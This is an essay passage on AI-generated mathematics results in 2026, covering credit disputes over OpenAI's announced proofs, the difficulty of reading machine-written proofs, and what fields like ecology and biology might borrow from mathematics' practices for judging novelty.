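Even careful lists of open research problems need corrections. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), one such list, removed a problem whose answer turned out to be already in the literature. It also rejected a version of a famous conjecture because that version followed trivially from a standard assumption in set theory.

A problem's place on a list does not measure its importance precisely either. According to *About FrontierMath*, Epoch AI relies on mathematicians' opinions to sort the open problems in its benchmark into tiers of significance.

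### Disputes over credit

A theorem can be new even if an important part of its proof is not. In August 2026, OpenAI announced ten results by Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI said in its press release that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Howlett reports in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that two groups of specialists disagreed.

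One result improved the best estimate of how tightly balls can fill a space with very many dimensions. Steven Miller of Yeshiva University said the proof depended on an argument from a 2016 paper Miller wrote with a collaborator, and OpenAI had presented it as its own. Miller called this systematic and said it pointed to research misconduct.

Another result answered an old question in group theory by constructing a group that simpler groups cannot approximate in a particular way. The key step in the proof combined ideas from two papers, from 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote both, called the new proof "creative and at the same time elementary". Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit these ideas in the paper, but he criticized the publicity for suggesting that people had made no progress.

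OpenAI responded by correcting the wording of its announcement, which had made the results look more original than they were. The missing citation doesn't prove that anyone at the company meant to hide Miller's work, since a model can reproduce an argument from its training without identifying the source. But OpenAI chose to publish the proof, so it was responsible for searching for earlier work first. Feng and colleagues argue that people should write mathematics papers because only people can take responsibility for giving proper credit.

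The disputes continued in September, when OpenAI said its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An argument over credit followed, and *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company denied any ties to other research. In November, the Yang–Mills committee accepted that proof but wrote that the earlier work behind it was "not properly credited".

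These complaints concern only the narrower claim that the method is also new. They don't affect whether the theorems are true or the problems solved. To learn what an AI system contributed, a reader has to check separately whether the theorem and the main steps of its proof are new, just as one checks each part of any claim when searching for earlier work.

### Proofs that few people understand

Mathematicians also want to know why a theorem is true, and they do not learn that from a proof checker. In an article quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), Melissa Lee of Monash University describes a senior colleague who found a favourite problem among those OpenAI had solved in October. The colleague found the paper unintelligible and, as a journal editor, would have put it "straight into the bin".

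Readers also had little information about how the model reached its results. OpenAI released summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of them, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). A group of mathematicians advising the company had asked AI developers to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use. OpenAI refused, saying it needed such tests to develop better tools for science. Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026) reports that the advisers called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

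An unreadable proof can still be useful, because once mathematicians know that a statement is true, they can rely on it in their own proofs and stop looking for counterexamples. But they can't use the proof's ideas elsewhere. The unit distance result spread quickly partly because nine mathematicians published a companion paper with a simpler version of the proof. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects that people could do many new things with the ideas in the October papers if they understood them, and sees this as a reason to keep human understanding central.

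Reading the papers will take a long time, and hobbyists are writing more of them. Bloom complains about AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages that no person has read or ever will. Terence Tao, quoted by Willison, worries that a mere rumour about someone's work on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it first. This gives mathematicians a reason to keep promising ideas to themselves. If they do, it will become harder to find out which ideas are new.

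### What other fields can borrow

Some of these practices would work well in literature reviews and data analysis. Bat specialists could publish a list of unanswered questions, such as whether slowing wind turbines changes the size of bat populations, and state what evidence would settle each one. If an agent answered a question on the list, the question's presence there would already be some evidence that the answer was new and important. Agents like Kosmos often choose a claim after seeing the data, and people then have to work out whether anyone needed to know it.

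Developers in any field could also report how many questions they tried, as OpenAI did in October. Reviewers could compare the announced claim with the one that was tested, as the Yang–Mills committee did. The two can differ in biology as well, where Kosmos's claim about ageing neurons went beyond its data on gene activity.

A proof checker can't verify findings that depend on measurements or published sources. Rerunning an agent's notebook can confirm the calculations but not the measurements behind them. For example, a count of bats killed by wind turbines may be wrong because searchers missed half the carcasses. In a literature review, software can confirm that a quotation appears in a paper, but not that the paper is right.

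Claims about the world are also rarely as absolute as theorems. A single counterexample disproves a conjecture about all mathematical groups, but one wind farm where slowing the turbines saved no bats would hardly affect a claim about the average wind farm. Unlike a proved theorem, which stays proved, a finding about bats in Texas may not hold in Germany.

Failed attempts also cost far less in mathematics than in a laboratory. OpenAI's model failed on about 3,600 of its 4,000 problems in October, and those failures used only computing time. A biologist who tested 4,000 hypotheses with the same success rate would have to pay for about 3,600 failed experiments. Machine learning is an intermediate case, since a computer can run every experiment but cannot certify the conclusion. Agents' studies in that field have contained few new ideas.
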